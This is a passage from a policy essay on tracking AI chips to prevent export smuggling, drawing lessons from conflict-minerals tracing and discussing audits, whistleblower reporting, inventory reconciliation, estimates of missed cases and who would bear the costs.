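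This would solve the staffing problem, but importers would pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. BIS's power to punish auditors would help, but it would be safer for BIS to assign them at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work. Random assignment would also make it harder to arrange for a "friendly" auditor, as one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

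### Making it safe to report a customer

A company that reports a suspicious buyer may lose a customer and expose its own mistakes. ERAI's confidential database received far more reports of suspect parts than GIDEP did. This suggests that companies report more when reporting is less likely to hurt them, although ERAI also covers a larger market, which could explain part of the difference.

Export law gives chip sellers another reason to avoid finding out too much. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know the distributor or reseller intends to divert them. BIS therefore requires exporters to look into warning signs and forbids them to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. But it could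 be hard to prove that a company deliberately avoided asking a question.

Location checks may make this less of a problem for chips than it was for military parts. A chip that stops replying gives BIS a warning without anyone having to accuse a customer. But the missing reply doesn't show who arranged the shipment, which an employee who saw the false lease might know. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that CNAS researchers recommended ways for employees to report smuggling anonymously.

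Congress could protect chip sellers from lawsuits over honest reports, as it did for defence contractors. If it does, it should also set a short deadline for reporting, so that sellers don't wait to collect more evidence. Confidential reports to BIS would probably work better than anonymous ones. If BIS knew who had made a report but didn't tell the customer, it could ask follow-up questions and would be less vulnerable to false accusations from competitors.

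### Where smugglers would go next

There is good evidence that stricter tracking moves only part of the problem elsewhere. Armed groups in Congo moved towards gold after the 3T minerals became harder to sell. Moreau-Kastler compared exports of 3T minerals from Congo and its neighbours with exports of other minerals and exports from other countries. The American disclosure rule reduced the region's 3T exports by an estimated 76.5 per cent. About 18 per cent of that drop was due to traders avoiding the rule through "legal havens", countries whose secrecy makes it hard to find out who is buying and selling. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin's *Supply Chain Due Diligence* gives 24 per cent, based on an earlier version of the study.

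Either figure suggests that most of the trade did not take this detour. But the study measures mineral exports, so it doesn't show how much armed groups earned from gold instead. Trade data also leave out undeclared ore.

Instead of buying smuggled chips, customers could rent chips abroad, which is often legal. A developer could also spread a training run across several small sites to attract less attention. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that this is less efficient and therefore takes more chips, which would be hard to obtain if a registry covered most of the world's supply. The authorities would also be alerted if many chips stopped reporting their locations at once. But inspectors might have to monitor quite small sites, because several groups of around 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run.

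Exemptions also give companies ways to avoid tracking. IMPACT reports that companies increasingly rely on recycled metal to avoid tracing newly mined material. Similarly, a chip owner who could scrap 500 GPUs on paper without showing them to anyone could sell them instead, so the registry should require proof of destruction. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while such purchases remain a small part of the market. This seems reasonable, because a smuggler would need at least 1,250 of them to collect 10,000 chips, but BIS would have to watch for a sudden increase in small orders.

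To find chips that have left by a route nobody thought of, BIS could compare production with reported stocks:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips in use − chips in storage or transit − chips scrapped

Suppose that manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips. Owners report 930,000 in use, 45,000 in storage or transit and 10,000 scrapped, which leaves 15,000 unexplained. Late or mistaken reports on 1.5 per cent of the chips could account for all of them, so the total alone would be weak evidence of smuggling. BIS would learn more by comparing the figures for each company, because paperwork errors should be spread across many owners, while a smuggled shipment would leave a large gap at one or two.

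The comparison should be more reliable for chips than for Rwandan coltan, because the foundry, the packaging firm and the designer can each count the same chips, whereas outsiders can't check what the mines produce. Figures for current stocks would be harder to get. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can tell from its existing records how much exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but not what the customer still has. Data centres in BIS's programme for pre-approved foreign buyers already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could require the same of other large owners.

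### Counting the chips that the checks miss

Large numbers of filings, tags or inspections can make a failing system look successful. For example, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that American companies made more than 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, and that BIS selected 642 of them for a check after delivery. Ninety-nine of these checks were still open in BIS's case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of them.

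BIS's staff also failed to act on some of the results. They had not put the Chinese companies involved in 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list, and for five checks they had not opened a preliminary investigation. Managers learned about the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the software could not send reminders. The total of 642 checks also included 23 visits that nobody made, so it overstated how much work BIS had done.

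Still, activity can be useful even when it doesn't achieve its main purpose. According to Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, companies identified more than a thousand smelters and refiners in their conflict minerals filings, compared with about 180 known before. That gave auditors and campaigners many more places to investigate. Agencies also count inspections because they can't directly count successful smuggling.

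BIS should therefore publish what happened after its checks as well as how many it made. Each failed check needs an officer responsible for it, a deadline and enough money to investigate. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual budget for export enforcement.

BIS should also publish an estimate of the smuggling it misses. Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known, but BIS could estimate it by comparing two independent sources. If random checks find *a* cases, tips reveal *b*, and *c* cases appear in both groups, then:

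total cases ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *c*

For example, if checks find 40 cases, tips reveal 30 and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 100, of which BIS would have found 58. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate for smuggling would probably be too low, because large cases are easier to find by either route. BIS could also test the system by having investigators pose as smugglers and recording how often someone noticed, much as GAO investigators posed as buyers of military parts.

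### What tracking would cost, and who would pay

Tracking is hard to justify for a 50-cent fastener, unless its failure could disable a weapon. For AI chips, the estimated cost is a tiny fraction of the price. Grunewald puts private audits at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 a chip, which is about 0.005 per cent of the purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit to a foreign data centre, although Grunewald expects auditors to find cheaper methods. Even if the audits cost ten times as much, a year of them would add only about 0.05 per cent to the price of a chip.

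The registry and mail-in checks that CNAS proposed would cost about $11 million a year, or $11 a chip for a stock of one million. Staff would account for $9.9 million of this, and each check would cost about $200. Increasing the number of checks from 500 to 5,000 a year would therefore add less than $1 million. The estimate has no separate amount for investigating owners whose chips fail a check, which could easily become the largest expense.

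Tracing minerals has burdened the people who produce them much more than the companies covered by the American rule. Moreau-Kastler estimates that the average covered company's administrative costs rose by about $30,000 a year. But the region's mineral exports fell by as much as they would have after a 25 per cent increase in tariffs, and local prices dropped by about 16 per cent. Companies at the mining end of the supply chain also provide 80 per cent of ITSCI's funding, according to IMPACT.

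Buyers of AI chips can afford to pay much more easily than Congolese miners can. A charge of $50 on a $40,000 chip would add 0.125 per cent to the price and raise $50 million for every million chips, enough to pay for CNAS's programme and a good number of investigators. BIS could collect it from Nvidia, AMD and other designers at the first sale, and they would probably pass it on to their customers. Because BIS would already have the money, it would not lose income by acting against a customer, whereas ITSCI loses income when it suspends an exporter. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Congress would have to design the charge as a fee that matches the cost of the checks and investigations.
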